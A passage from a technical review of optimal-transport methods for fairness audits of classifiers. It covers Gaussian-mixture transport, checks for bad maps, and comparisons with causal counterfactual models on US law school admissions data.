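With one feature, sorting gives the exact map. The top 40% of the source's upper cluster stays in the upper cluster, and the other 60% goes to the lower one. A person at 2.2 gets a counterpart at 1.46, while a person at 2.0 gets one at −1.23. The affine map matches the exact map for most people, but it wrongly gives everyone between 2.14 and 2.71, 16% of the group, counterparts that the classifier rejects.

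Luis Caffarelli proved that the optimal map is smooth inside the source region if the target region is convex (has no gaps or dents). *Discontinuities in optimal transport between nonconvex domains* (2026) studies nonconvex targets, where the map may have to split the source apart. Gaussian clusters have thin tails that reach into the gap, so the exact map in this example is continuous, but it is so steep near 2.13 that it effectively splits the source there.

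### Matching clusters before people

Delon and Desolneux's method, which Chen, Georgiou and Tannenbaum (2017), in *Optimal transport for Gaussian mixture models*, had reached by another route, needs only the Gaussian formula and a small linear programme:

1. Fit a Gaussian mixture to each group.
2. Compute the squared Gaussian distance W₂² between every source cluster k and every target cluster l.
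3. Choose the share wₖₗ of the population that goes from k to l so that Σ wₖₗ W₂²(k, l) is as small as possible. The shares leaving each source cluster must add up to its weight, and so must those arriving at each target cluster.
4. Move people from k to l with the optimal affine map Tₖₗ between those two clusters.

In the example, staying in a cluster costs nothing and crossing between clusters costs 4² = 16. The lower cluster has to grow from 50% to 80%, so the cheapest plan is

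| | To lower cluster | To upper cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From lower cluster | 50% | 0% |
| From upper cluster | 30% | 20% |

60% of the upper cluster moves down by exactly 4, and the other 40% stays where it is. About 97.7% of those who stay are above the cutoff, and almost nobody else is, so the predicted acceptance rate is 0.2 × 97.7% = 19.5%, which matches the true rate.

The size of the linear programme depends on the number of clusters, not the number of people. With ten clusters in each group, there are 100 distances to compute, and some optimal plan uses at most 19 of the cluster pairs. Delon and Desolneux used ten clusters to transfer the colours of one painting to another. Each image had about 800,000 pixels, too many for exact transport to be practical, but their method took less than a minute.

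Chen and colleagues derive this programme by treating each cluster as a single point in a space of Gaussians. Delon and Desolneux restrict the ordinary transport problem to couplings that are Gaussian mixtures and prove that the answer is the same. If the target isn't an affine image of the source, the optimal plan for the ordinary problem is never a Gaussian mixture, so the method can't find it.

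### How far the plan is from optimal

The square root of the minimum in step 3 is the mixture distance, MW₂. Delon and Desolneux prove that

W₂ ≤ MW₂ ≤ W₂ + √(2 Σₖ πₖ tr Σₖ) + √(2 Σₗ πₗ tr Σₗ),

where the first sum runs over the source clusters, the second runs over the target clusters, and π is a cluster's weight. The lower bound holds because MW₂ considers fewer couplings. For the upper bound, they replace each mixture with a fine scatter of points. The two distances agree for points, and the triangle inequality then adds one detour per group, whose length depends only on how spread out the clusters are.

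In the example, W₂ is about 1.78, MW₂ is 2.19, and the upper bound is 3.19. Chen and colleagues call MW₂ a very good approximation when clusters are narrow compared with the distances between them. Here the clusters are four standard deviations from the midpoint between them, but MW₂ still overestimates the squared cost by about 50% (4.8 instead of 3.15).

The extra transport cost comes from pairs of people whose order the plan reverses. For example, it can move someone from 2.5 to −1.5 while leaving someone else at −1. The exact map moves people from the bottom of the upper cluster to the top of the lower one, so those who change clusters move by 3.2 on average instead of 4.

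The choice of plan changes who is in the flipset. Both plans flip 29.3% of the source group, all from accepted to rejected. The exact map flips the accepted applicants who score below 2.14, while the mixture plan gives every accepted applicant the same 60% chance of a rejected counterpart, however high their score. An auditor who wants the most similar pairs, as Black and colleagues did, should prefer the exact map when it is feasible to compute. The mixture plan makes more sense if the clusters are real categories, such as job levels, because it compares people who hold similar positions within their categories.

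### Random counterparts and their average

Someone in the upper cluster now has two possible counterparts. The mixture plan is a coupling, and it assigns the counterpart Tₖₗ(x) with probability

pₖₗ(x) = wₖₗ gₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼ gⱼ(x),

where gₖ is the density of source cluster k. An auditor can draw a counterpart at random using these probabilities. The moved group then follows the target distribution, apart from sampling noise, but two similar people may get very different counterparts.

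It is tempting to remove the randomness by averaging each person's possible counterparts. For the upper cluster this gives

0.4x + 0.6(x − 4) = x − 2.4,

which moves the whole cluster to −0.4, back in the gap. Delon and Desolneux give an even starker example in which the source is a single standard Gaussian and the target is two equal clusters at −a and a. Averaging leaves everyone exactly where they started, however large a is.

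Another option is to keep only the most likely counterpart. *Efficient Numerical Strategies for Entropy-Regularized Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (2025) describes both this option and averaging for three-dimensional shapes. Averaging gives a smooth map, while the most likely counterpart is always a real target point. In the two-cluster example, moving down is more likely than staying, so keeping only the most likely counterpart sends everyone in the upper cluster down.

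| Method | Where the upper cluster goes | Average squared distance | Predicted rate | Reported gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact map | Top 40% to upper cluster, rest to lower | 3.15 | 19.5% | 29 points |
| One affine map | Around 0.43 | 1.59 | 4.0% | 45 points |
| Mixture, random counterparts | 40% to +2, 60% to −2 | 4.80 | 19.5% | 29 points |
| Mixture, averaged counterparts | Around −0.4 | 2.88 | 0.1% | 49 points |
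| Mixture, most likely counterpart | Around −2 | 8.00 | 0.0% | 49 points |

Averaging the counterparts gives a worse answer than the single affine map. Delon and Desolneux still use averaging for colour transfer because random counterparts make the picture noisy, and a slightly wrong shade does little harm in a painting. The harm can be greater in an audit, because a classifier with a cutoff can give the average of two people a decision that neither of them would get.

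Fortunately, the auditor can average the decisions instead of the features. The probability that a person's decision differs from their counterpart's is

Σₖₗ pₖₗ(x) |h(x) − h(Tₖₗ(x))|.

This requires running the classifier once for each possible counterpart, but no random draws. It produces a flip probability for each person instead of a yes or no. The transparency report can use the same probabilities as weights.

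### How many clusters, and whether they mean anything

The usual way to fit a mixture is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from a guess at the clusters and computes the probability that each person belongs to each one. It then uses those probabilities to recalculate every cluster's weight, mean and covariance, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. The answer can depend on the starting guess. Boïté, Tanguy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differentiable Expectation-Maximisation and Applications to Gaussian Mixture Model Optimal Transport* that no best-fitting mixture exists, because the likelihood grows without limit as one cluster shrinks onto a single person.

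The auditor also has to choose the number of clusters, K. With K = 1, the method is the single affine map. If every person is a separate cluster and the groups have the same size, it becomes exact matching, with the unstable counterparts that Black and colleagues found. Delon and Desolneux moved 40 points onto 40 others with K set to 1, 5, 10 and 40. The results came closer to the target as K grew, especially with random counterparts. They generally use K = 10, which they call a compromise because a large K makes the map less regular and slower to compute.

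A common rule is to choose the K with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the mixture fits the data better and rises with each extra parameter. This is a reasonable starting point, but the AIC measures how well the mixture describes one group, not how good the counterparts are.

An error in the weights shifts the audit's predicted acceptance rate by almost the same amount. If EM put 25% of the target in the upper cluster instead of 20%, the predicted rate would be 24.4%, nearly five points too high. More data usually helps, but not always. Boïté and colleagues fitted mixtures of three clusters to samples of 1,000 to 20,000 points, 40 times for each size. The error in MW₂ fell steadily as the sample grew when the clusters were moderately or well separated, but stayed flat when they overlapped heavily.

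This is because very different sets of clusters can produce nearly the same population. *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models* (2026) treats estimating a population's distribution and recovering its hidden clusters as separate problems. For Gaussian clusters that differ only in their means, similar clusters guarantee similar populations, but the reverse is much harder to establish. For example, an equal mixture of Gaussian clusters with means −0.5 and 0.5, both with variance 1, is very close to a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.25. The shares of the two populations below any cutoff differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

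An auditor could easily fit one cluster to one such group and two clusters to the other. The mixture plan would then move each person up or down by about 0.5 at random, although the groups are practically identical. If the classifier accepts everyone above zero, 19% of people would get a counterpart with the opposite decision. Both groups have a 50% acceptance rate, so comparing the rates would show no disparity.

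*Slicing the Gaussian Mixture Wasserstein Distance* (2025) notes, citing Delon and Desolneux, that MW₂ and W₂ are not equivalent distances. Delon and Desolneux give the example of approximating a Gaussian with covariance Σ by more and more points. The W₂ distance between the Gaussian and the points shrinks to zero, but the MW₂ distance approaches √(2 tr Σ) because the method treats each point as its own tiny cluster.

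The moved group can reach the target even if the clusters don't correspond to real subgroups, but the choice of clusters affects who is paired with whom. If the clusters correspond to something the auditor can observe, such as job level, splitting the data by that variable is safer than estimating the clusters with EM. Otherwise the auditor should repeat the audit with several values of K and report how much the flipset changes.

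### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Recent extensions of the method are only partly useful for audits. *A Relaxed Wasserstein Distance Formulation for Mixtures of Radially Contoured Distributions* (2025) replaces the Gaussian clusters with other radially contoured ones, which could help with heavy-tailed features such as income. Delon and Desolneux had already noted that t-distributions would work. *An Explicit Surrogate for Gaussian Mixture Flow Matching with Wasserstein Gap Bounds* (2026) connects each pair of clusters by a path along which the mean and covariance change linearly, and uses these paths to build a flow from one mixture to the other.

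Two other variants relax the requirement to reach the target. Boïté and colleagues propose an unbalanced version that penalises a mismatch in the weights instead of forbidding it, partly so that outlying clusters have less influence. *Entropic Partial Optimal Transport and Partial Gromov–Wasserstein Distance between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) lets a plan match only part of each mixture, and one of its constructions averages the counterparts to get a map.

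Both ideas are risky in an audit, because a difference in weights may be what the auditor is trying to measure. In the two-cluster example, if the penalty is low enough, violating the weights adds less to the objective than the 16 added by each crossing. Nearly every matched pair then stays within one cluster, and the 29-point gap nearly disappears.

### One affine map per cluster: fairness experiments from 2019

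An earlier method avoids random counterparts by giving each source cluster a single partner. Hoyos-Idrobo (2019), in *Local Bures-Wasserstein Transport*, fits the same number of clusters to both groups, then pairs them one to one so that the total squared distance between their means is as small as possible. Each person belongs to their most likely cluster and moves with that cluster's affine map. (Valero-Leal and colleagues also extend their recourse method to mixtures, with several affine maps in place of one.)

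The pairing does not depend on the clusters' weights. In the two-cluster example, it matches each cluster with the identical cluster in the other group and moves nobody, so the predicted acceptance rate stays at 48.9% and an audit would report no gap. Several affine maps can therefore do worse than one if the groups differ mainly in how many people each cluster contains.

Hoyos-Idrobo used the method to train fairer classifiers rather than to audit existing ones. The experiments moved both groups to a distribution halfway between them, so that a classifier trained on the result would be less able to tell them apart. The data included German and Taiwanese credit records, the Adult census data, COMPAS, and a wine dataset with red and white wines treated as the protected groups. Each test used ten random splits, learning the maps from 70% of the data and applying them to the other 30%.

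The fairness score measured how well a classifier's predictions revealed group membership, with zero meaning not at all. The score improved for logistic regression with no significant loss of accuracy, and for gradient-boosted trees with some loss. It did not improve for random forests or nearest-neighbour classifiers.

No classifier could have told the two moved groups apart if their distributions had been the same. Random forests and nearest-neighbour methods pick up local patterns well, so their results suggest that the maps left local differences behind. One possible cause is that both groups must have the same number of clusters, which Hoyos-Idrobo lists as a limitation. The number of clusters with the best AIC differed between the groups in most of the datasets.

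In a separate test on interpolating shapes, however, the method ran about 80 times faster on average than a linear version of an established way to learn transport maps.

### Neural maps and split clusters

A neural network can in principle learn a map with a different slope in every region, without anyone choosing clusters. But networks usually produce smooth functions, and the exact map here has to jump. Almost 8% of the source group lies between 2.0 and 2.2, where the correct counterpart changes by 2.7. A network that smooths the jump over that range will map some of these people into the gap.

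*An Optimal Transport-Based Generative Model for Bayesian Posterior Sampling* (2025) deals with this by writing the convex function in Brenier's theorem, whose gradient is the map, as the maximum of several convex functions. The gradient can jump where the maximum switches from one function to another, so the map can split a cluster into separate pieces.

A popular way to learn the optimal map is to train two networks against each other. The network T proposes a counterpart for each person, and the network V gives every point in feature space a reward. The training objective is

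max over V, min over T: E[c(X, T(X)) − V(T(X))] + E[V(Y)],

where c is the transport cost and Y is a real member of the target group. T looks for counterparts that are cheap to reach and have a high reward. V raises the reward where real people are and lowers it where too many counterparts have gathered.

*Overcoming Fake Solutions in Semi-Dual Neural Optimal Transport* (Choi, Choi and Kwon, 2025) shows that a map can reach the best possible value of this objective and still be wrong. In one example, the source is spread along a horizontal line and the target along a parallel line one unit above it. The optimal map moves everyone straight up one unit. But with one optimal choice of V, T can move everyone to any other height at no penalty, and so miss the target entirely.

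This can't happen if the source group spreads out in every direction of feature space. Audit data often don't spread out this way, because a feature may be constant within a group or be the exact sum of two others. To address this, Choi and colleagues add random noise to the source during training and gradually reduce it. Their method can also learn random counterparts where no single map exists.

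They also cite a result that any solution of this objective that reaches the target is the optimal map. Assuming that training has found a solution, the auditor then needs to check only the fit.

The same reasoning fails for flow-based maps, which move people gradually along a path that a network learns. *On the Relation between Rectified Flows and Optimal Transport* (2025) refutes an earlier theorem that, for one such method, zero training loss implies an optimal coupling. Its counterexample uses distributions made of separate pieces, like clusters with an empty gap between them. *Potential Matching Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that its flow finds the optimal map if the moving population always covers the whole space. Without that condition, the training loss can be zero while the map pairs the wrong people.

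A Gaussian mixture has positive density everywhere, so that guarantee could apply in theory. But a sample of a few thousand people may include no one in the gap between clusters, and a network trained on that sample has little to constrain its output there.

### Checks that expose a bad map

The easiest check is to compare the predicted acceptance rate with the rate for real members of the target group. This reveals the error in the single affine map here, which predicts 4.0% instead of 19.5%. But a map can pass this check by luck. If the classifier accepted everyone above 0.53 instead of 1, the same map would predict the correct acceptance rate, 20.0%, even though it still puts 39% of the group in the gap. The auditor should therefore compare acceptance rates at many cutoffs, and also compare the predicted and real distributions of the classifier's score and each feature.

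A classifier two-sample test also covers combinations of features, which these comparisons can miss. The auditor mixes the counterparts with an equal number of real target members and trains a new classifier to tell them apart. If the map is good, the new classifier's accuracy on fresh data should be close to 50%. In the two-cluster example, the best possible classifier would identify 87% of people correctly under the affine map and 65% under the one-to-one pairing that moves nobody.

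*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) adds that the trained classifier can show how the two samples differ. Here it would be most confident about the counterparts that lie between 0 and 1, so the auditor can see where the map has gone wrong.

Failing this test is much more informative than passing it. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) finds that a neural network trained on few samples can score 50% even when the distributions differ. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) offers a version of the test that works much better with a weak classifier. A simple precaution is to run the test on a map known to be bad, such as one that leaves everyone in place. If the bad map passes, a pass for the real map is little evidence that it works.

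Both checks measure only whether the moved group looks like the target. The random shifts between practically identical groups, which flipped 19% of people, would pass both. To catch such shifts, the auditor has to compare the map's transport cost with that of an exact matching on a sample. The two should be close. The random shifts have a transport cost of 0.26, while the optimal cost is close to zero. A cost that is too low is also a bad sign, as it was for the Chicago map. In the two-cluster example, the affine map has a cost of 1.59, while the optimal cost is 3.15.

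*Do Neural Optimal Transport Solvers Work?* (2021) scores maps directly on test problems whose true optimal map T* is known:

100 × E‖T(X) − T*(X)‖² / (variance of the target).

A score of zero means the map is optimal, and a score of 100 or more means it is far from optimal. The paper includes the single affine map as a baseline, and a neural map that can't score lower than this baseline isn't worth the extra effort.

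A map with a better score can still give a worse audit. In the two-cluster example, the averaged mixture map scores better than the affine map (about 36 versus about 45), but it predicts an acceptance rate of 0.1%, further from the true 19.5% than the affine map's 4.0%. A map can lower its squared error by placing people between the two clusters when their cluster is uncertain, and this classifier's cutoff makes those in-between positions the most misleading.

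## Law school admissions: transport compared with a causal model

Because these checks compare whole groups, a map can pass all of them and still be wrong about what a particular person's features would have been had their race been different. A structural causal model gives those features correctly if its equations are right. Several researchers have compared such models with transport on the same US law school data and found that the two methods largely agree, though some of that agreement was guaranteed in advance.

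### The data and two causal models

The Law School Admission Council collected records on more than 20,000 students at 163 US law schools. Most studies of these records use race, undergraduate grade-point average (GPA), entrance exam (LSAT) score and average grade in the first year of law school. They train a model to predict the first-year grade from the other variables, then compare its predictions for Black and white students. None of these models is a real admissions rule, although a school could use one to decide admissions.

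Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) used the law school data in their paper *Counterfactual Fairness*, which introduced the criterion of that name. A model is counterfactually fair if its output for each person would have been the same had their protected attribute been different and their other features changed accordingly. The paper assumes that a hidden variable, knowledge, affects both GPA and LSAT and is independent of race and sex. In its model, GPA is normally distributed around a weighted sum of knowledge, race and sex. LSAT follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, whose average depends on the same three variables.

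Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) proposed a simpler model in *When Worlds Collide*. With S = 0 for Black students and S = 1 for white students,

LSAT = b₁ + w₁S + U₁

GPA = b₂ + w₂S + U₂.

The noise terms U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else that affects a student's scores. They are independent of race and of each other.

### A causal counterfactual in three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the standard procedure for computing a counterfactual from such equations. Take a Black student with an LSAT score of 33 and a GPA of 3.8, and suppose that b₁ = 29, w₁ = 8, b₂ = 2.9 and w₂ = 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

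1. Abduction: work out the student's noise terms from the observed scores. Here U₁ = 33 − 29 = 4 and U₂ = 3.8 − 2.9 = 0.9.
2. Action: replace the equation for race with S = 1 and leave the other equations alone.
3. Prediction: recompute the scores with the same noise. The LSAT score becomes 29 + 8 + 4 = 41, and the GPA becomes 2.9 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 4.1.

The noise terms and the constants b₁ and b₂ cancel out, so the counterpart is the student's own scores plus (8, 0.3). Every Black student gets the same shift, whatever their scores, which is why this student's counterpart has a GPA above the maximum of 4.0.

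De Lara and colleagues show that the shift is constant in every linear additive model, even if the features affect each other. Suppose each extra point of GPA also raises the LSAT score by 10. Changing race then adds 0.3 to GPA, which adds 3 to the LSAT score. A direct effect of 5 on the LSAT score would bring its total shift back to 8. In general, the shift from S = 0 to S = 1 is (I − M)⁻¹w, where the matrix M holds the features' effects on each other.

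An auditor can find this shift without knowing M or w. The noise has the same distribution in both groups, so the shift equals the difference between the groups' average features. All linear additive models of this kind therefore give the same counterparts, regardless of the direction of their causal arrows.

Kusner and colleagues' model has three unknowns for each student (knowledge, the noise in GPA and the noise in LSAT) but only two observed scores, so abduction gives only a probability distribution for knowledge. To compare the model with transport, Black and colleagues generated a value of knowledge for each student, switched the student's race and generated new scores. Generating new scores also redraws the noise, so a student whose GPA was unusually high for their knowledge tends to lose that advantage. This would happen even if the student's race stayed the same.

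### 811 flips and 835 flips

Black and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a student's first-year grade would be above the median, using LSAT, GPA, race and gender. They then compared its decisions for Black students with those for two sets of white counterparts. One set came from Kusner and colleagues' causal model, and the other came from a GAN trained on 1,008 Black and 14,649 white applicants.

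| | Causal model | Transport |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student fails, counterpart passes | 811 | 835 |
| Student passes, counterpart fails | 0 | 0 |
| LSAT shortfall in the flipset, standard deviations | 1.88 | 1.43 |
| GPA shortfall in the flipset, standard deviations | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The FlipTest paper concludes that its method can give "nearly identical results" without a causal model. But according to its appendix, the classifier passed no Black students. A Black student is therefore in the flipset whenever their counterpart passes, so randomly reassigning the counterparts among these students would still give 811 and 835 flips. The two totals show that similar numbers of counterparts passed, but not whether the methods paired students similarly.

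Comparing the features is a better test, and the two methods agree less closely on them. In both transparency reports, LSAT ranks above GPA and gender makes no difference. But the average LSAT difference is about 30% larger under the causal model, and students in the transport flipset tend to have higher scores than those in the causal flipset.

The totals also look too high. Because no Black student passes, exact maps in either direction would flip the same share of people, equal to the share of white applicants who pass. If the counts refer to the applicants used for training, the map from Black to white flips 83% and the reverse map flips 61%, so at least one of them must be quite inaccurate. If the true pass rate for white applicants is close to 61%, the causal model's 80% is wrong by almost as much as the 83% from the transport map it seems to confirm.

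### Similar pairs in the middle of the data

De Lara and colleagues compared individual pairs instead of totals. They fitted Russell and colleagues' linear model and estimated the optimal map from 800 students in each group. The two methods gave nearly the same shift where the data are dense.

The two methods differed for students with extreme values. The causal model gave some students GPAs above 4.0 because a constant shift ignores the limit. The transport map matched outliers poorly, probably because it had few nearby students to learn from.

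They also trained models to predict first-year grades while penalising differences between the predictions for matched students. Although the penalty used the transport pairs, it reduced the differences between the causal pairs by almost exactly the same amount. The models still gave varied predictions, so they did not achieve this by predicting the same grade for everyone.

### The conditions for exact agreement

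De Lara and colleagues prove that the causal counterfactual is the optimal transport map for squared distance if all of these conditions hold:

- The causal model has no loops, so no variable affects itself through others.
- No feature is a cause of the protected attribute, and no hidden common cause affects both. (Formally, the noise behind the attribute is independent of the noise behind the features.)
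- The equations are invertible, meaning that a person's features and group determine their noise terms.
- Each group's features have a density and finite variance.
- The function that takes each person to their causal counterpart is the gradient of a convex function.

To prove this, let f₀ and f₁ be the functions that turn noise into features for the two groups. If both functions are invertible, a person with features x in the first group has a single counterpart in the second, f₁(f₀⁻¹(x)). If nothing causes both the attribute and the features, the noise has the same distribution in both groups, so this map carries the first group's feature distribution exactly onto the second's observed distribution. It is therefore an exact transport map, and since it is also the gradient of a convex function, it must be the optimal one.

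A constant shift x + w is the gradient of ½‖x‖² + w · x, so the theorem covers every linear additive model that meets its other conditions. A constant shift is also an optimal map under FlipTest's squared L1 cost. The theorem also covers some nonlinear models, such as those in which changing group multiplies every feature by the same positive factor and then adds a constant. But Kusner and colleagues' model isn't invertible, so the theorem doesn't explain the FlipTest result.

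The condition on causes of the protected attribute can't be tested. De Lara and colleagues consider it plausible for race and sex, which presumably have no causes among the features. A hidden common cause is harder to rule out. Suppose being white raises a score by 5 points, and white students also score 3 points higher for a reason not caused by race. The causal shift is then 5 points, but the optimal transport map shifts every student's score by 8.

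The way people are selected into the data can have the same effect. The law school records include only people who enrolled. If admission depended on both race and test scores, the noise terms could differ between Black and white students even if they didn't differ between Black and white applicants.

The last condition is the most restrictive, and De Lara and colleagues admit that working out which equations satisfy it is tedious when there is more than one feature.

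### A squared term breaks the agreement

Their counterexample changes very little:

X₁ = U₁

X₂ = S·X₁² + U₂.

The protected attribute S has no effect on the first feature. In group 1, it adds the square of the first feature to the second. The causal counterpart of someone in group 0 is therefore

T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + x₁²).

The model meets every condition except the last. If T were the gradient of some function, the rate at which its first output changes with x₂ would equal the rate at which its second output changes with x₁, but the first rate is 0 and the second is 2x₁.

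Two people are enough to show that the optimal transport map differs somewhere from the causal model's pairing. The causal model matches (2, 0) with (2, 4) and (1, 2) with (1, 3), for a total squared distance of 16 + 1 = 17. Swapping the counterparts gives 10 + 5 = 15, so the causal pairing doesn't minimize the total squared distance.

If the audited classifier uses only the first feature, the causal model produces no flips, because changing group does not change that feature. The optimal map generally changes both features, so it can produce flips, as it did for the job applicants in the Gaussian example.

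### What the agreement is evidence for

A linear additive model implies that one group's distribution is a shifted copy of the other's, and the optimal map between them is that shift. The close match between the two methods in the middle of the law school data is therefore good evidence that the groups differ there mainly by a shift. The match is also a useful check on the software, but it isn't independent evidence that either method gives the right counterpart for an individual.

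Data on the two groups can't supply that evidence. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, with mean 0 in group 0 and mean 2 in group 1. The causal models X = 2S + U and X = 2S + (1 − 2S)U both fit perfectly, but the second reverses the sign of the noise U in group 1. Someone in group 0 with a value of 1.5 therefore has a counterpart at 3.5 under the first model and at 0.5 under the second. The three exact maps between the Gaussian groups of job applicants raised the same problem.

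Most people would find the reversed model absurd for test scores because it would turn the strongest Black students into the weakest white ones, but this objection relies on a judgement about how scores arise.

The data can rule out some models. The linear model produces GPAs above 4.0, so it is wrong near the upper limit. An auditor can also compare the causal counterparts with real white students, using the same checks as for a transport map. If the equations are right and there is no hidden common cause, the two groups should match, so a mismatch means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

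### Transport along a causal graph

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, without giving the equations. Plečko and Meinshausen (2020), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, use the graph to adjust one feature at a time. Each person keeps their percentile in every feature, measured among people with similar values of that feature's causes. Agathe Fernandes Machado, Arthur Charpentier and Ewen Gallic develop the same idea with optimal transport in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*. The two methods differ mainly in how they estimate the percentiles.

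For the law school data, Fernandes Machado and colleagues assume that race affects both GPA and LSAT, and that GPA affects LSAT. A Black student at the 40th percentile for GPA gets the GPA at the 40th percentile of white students, written GPA*. The LSAT score then becomes

LSAT* = Q₁(F₀(LSAT | GPA) | GPA*),

where F₀ gives the student's LSAT percentile among Black students with a similar GPA, and Q₁ gives the score at that percentile among white students with a GPA near GPA*. To estimate these percentiles, the method gives more weight to students whose GPAs are closer. This becomes harder as a feature gains more causes, because fewer people are similar on all of them.

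The method gives the true causal counterfactual if the graph is right, the noise terms are independent and each feature increases with its own noise term. It no longer needs the causal map to be the gradient of a convex function, so it handles the squared-term example correctly. In that example, the first feature has the same distribution in both groups, so the method leaves it unchanged. It then shifts the second feature by x₁² among people with the same x₁.

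Fernandes Machado and colleagues compared the three methods on 1,282 Black and 18,285 white students. With a logistic regression that used race, replacing Black students with their white counterparts raised the average predicted probability of an above-median grade by 37.2 percentage points under sequential transport, 37.3 under ordinary optimal transport and 38.1 under the quantile method. Without race as an input, the increases were 18.2, 18.2 and 19.2 points. The researchers describe the results as similar, but every map that exactly reproduces the white students' distribution gives the same average change, so these figures don't test how the methods pair students with counterparts.

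The pairing matters once the students are split by their actual grades. The next table is for the model that uses race, and a student is counted as passing if the predicted probability is above 50%.

| Features given to the model | Above-median students who pass | Below-median students who pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black students' own | 0% | 0% |
| Own scores, race changed to white | 15% | 8% |
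| Optimal transport counterparts | 64% | 57% |
| Quantile method counterparts | 66% | 63% |
| Sequential transport counterparts | 68% | 64% |
| White students' own | 65% | 51% |

The methods differ by up to seven points, and some of that is probably estimation error. About half of white students must be above the median, so roughly 58% of them pass. The overall pass rate for the sequential counterparts must be between 64% and 68%, which is too high. The rate for the optimal-transport counterparts is between 57% and 64%, so it could be right.

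The direction of the arrows can also change the answer for an individual. In a simulation with two features, one person had a score of 18.2%. Their counterpart's score was 61.4% if the first feature causes the second, 56.3% if the second causes the first, and 56.5% under optimal transport. Sequential transport can break the increase down by step. For the 61.4% counterpart, the published steps are −10.7 points for the group label, +15.6 for the first feature and +38.2 for the second. (The printed formula for the score gives +19.5 for the group label, so the authors seem to have used the opposite sign in this calculation.)

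In another simulation, Fernandes Machado and colleagues used a graph with a wrong arrow between two independent features. Both features were spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one group and between 1 and 2 in the other. The wrong arrow barely changed the counterparts. This is a mild test, because when two features are independent, the percentile of one is the same whatever the value of the other.

Leaving a real arrow out of the causal graph is worse. If GPA affects LSAT but the graph omits that arrow, the method matches each score separately and gets the combinations of scores wrong. The auditor can catch this error by comparing the counterparts with real white students. A reversed arrow is harder to catch because either direction reproduces the white students' distribution exactly.

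### Equal treatment at each level of ability

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) move people's predicted scores instead of their features. They assume that race and a hidden ability V are independent, that both affect a student's features, and that V can be worked out from the features and race. To get a counterfactual, they keep V fixed, change race and draw new features at random, much as Black and colleagues did when they kept knowledge fixed.

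Under these assumptions, they prove that a model is counterfactually fair exactly when its predictions have the same distribution in both groups at every level of ability. They then derive the most accurate model that satisfies this. For a student in group s with features x and ability v, the fair prediction is

Σ w_k Q_k,v(F_s,v(f(x, s))),

where the sum runs over the groups k and f is the original model. F_s,v gives the student's percentile among members of their own group with the same ability, Q_k,v gives the prediction at that percentile in group k, and w_k is group k's share of the population. For example, a student at the 70th percentile gets the average of the two groups' 70th-percentile predictions, weighted by group size.

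In practice, the method divides ability into intervals. Narrow intervals compare more similar students but contain fewer of them. With the best interval width, the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3) for a sample of n people, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The paper also proves that no method can estimate the optimal fair model at a faster rate in general.

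Generali Lince and colleagues tested this on the law school data with two estimates of ability, one from Kusner and colleagues' causal model and the other from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that learns hidden variables. The table gives each result as a multiple of the original model's. The gaps are squared Wasserstein distances.

| Estimate of ability | Method | Prediction error | Gap at equal ability | Overall gap |
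| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal model | Predict from ability alone | 1.086 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Causal model | Equalise overall | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Causal model | Equalise at each ability | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| VAE | Predict from ability alone | 1.003 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| VAE | Equalise overall | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| VAE | Equalise at each ability | 1.002 | 0.2 | 0.77 |

With the causal model's estimate of ability, their method nearly closes both gaps and increases the error by only 5%. With the VAE's estimate, it leaves 77% of the overall gap. The VAE's "ability" evidently carries much of the racial difference in scores, which breaks the method's main assumption. A model that predicts from ability alone should have no overall gap if ability is independent of race, but with the VAE's estimate it keeps 69% of the original gap. Generali Lince and colleagues instead present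 the VAE results as a sign that the method is stable, though they acknowledge that bias may persist if the estimate of ability is entangled with the protected attribute.

A school could therefore call nearly the same predictions fair or unfair depending on how it estimated ability, which nobody can observe.

### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2023), Rosenblatt and Witter claimed that every counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity, and that a model with parity can easily be made counterfactually fair. Ricardo Silva, who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that the claimed equivalence doesn't hold.

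It is fairly uncontroversial that a model that treats all causally matched pairs alike satisfies demographic parity if no hidden common cause links the protected attribute to the features. Under that condition, the causal counterparts of Black students have the same distribution as real white students, so the causal pairing is an exact coupling and the result of De Lara and colleagues applies. They point out that the result holds even if the coupling comes from a wrong causal model.

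The converse is false. Generali Lince and colleagues simulate a feature that rises with ability in one group and falls with ability in the other. If we ignore the noise, a model that ranks people by this feature within their own group satisfies demographic parity, but it gives someone at the 90th percentile of ability a prediction at the 90th percentile in one group and at the 10th in the other.

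De Lara and colleagues showed earlier that a classifier with parity treats matched people alike under at least one coupling. This doesn't make the two criteria equivalent, because that coupling depends on the classifier, while a causal model fixes the coupling before anyone looks at the decisions. Being able to modify a model until it is fair doesn't make them equivalent either, because the modification changes individual predictions.

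The law school data are poorly suited to distinguishing group fairness from counterfactual fairness. If the groups differ by a constant shift w and the model's prediction is θ · x + γs, then moving to the other group changes everyone's prediction by θ · w + γ, which is also the gap between the groups' average predictions. If that gap is zero, no one's prediction changes, so the two criteria coincide. This probably explains why De Lara and colleagues found that a method designed only for group fairness behaved almost like a counterfactually fair one on these data. They suggested that linear models with so few features leave little room for other solutions, but under a constant shift the criteria coincide for linear models with any number of features.

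### Does an audit need a causal model?

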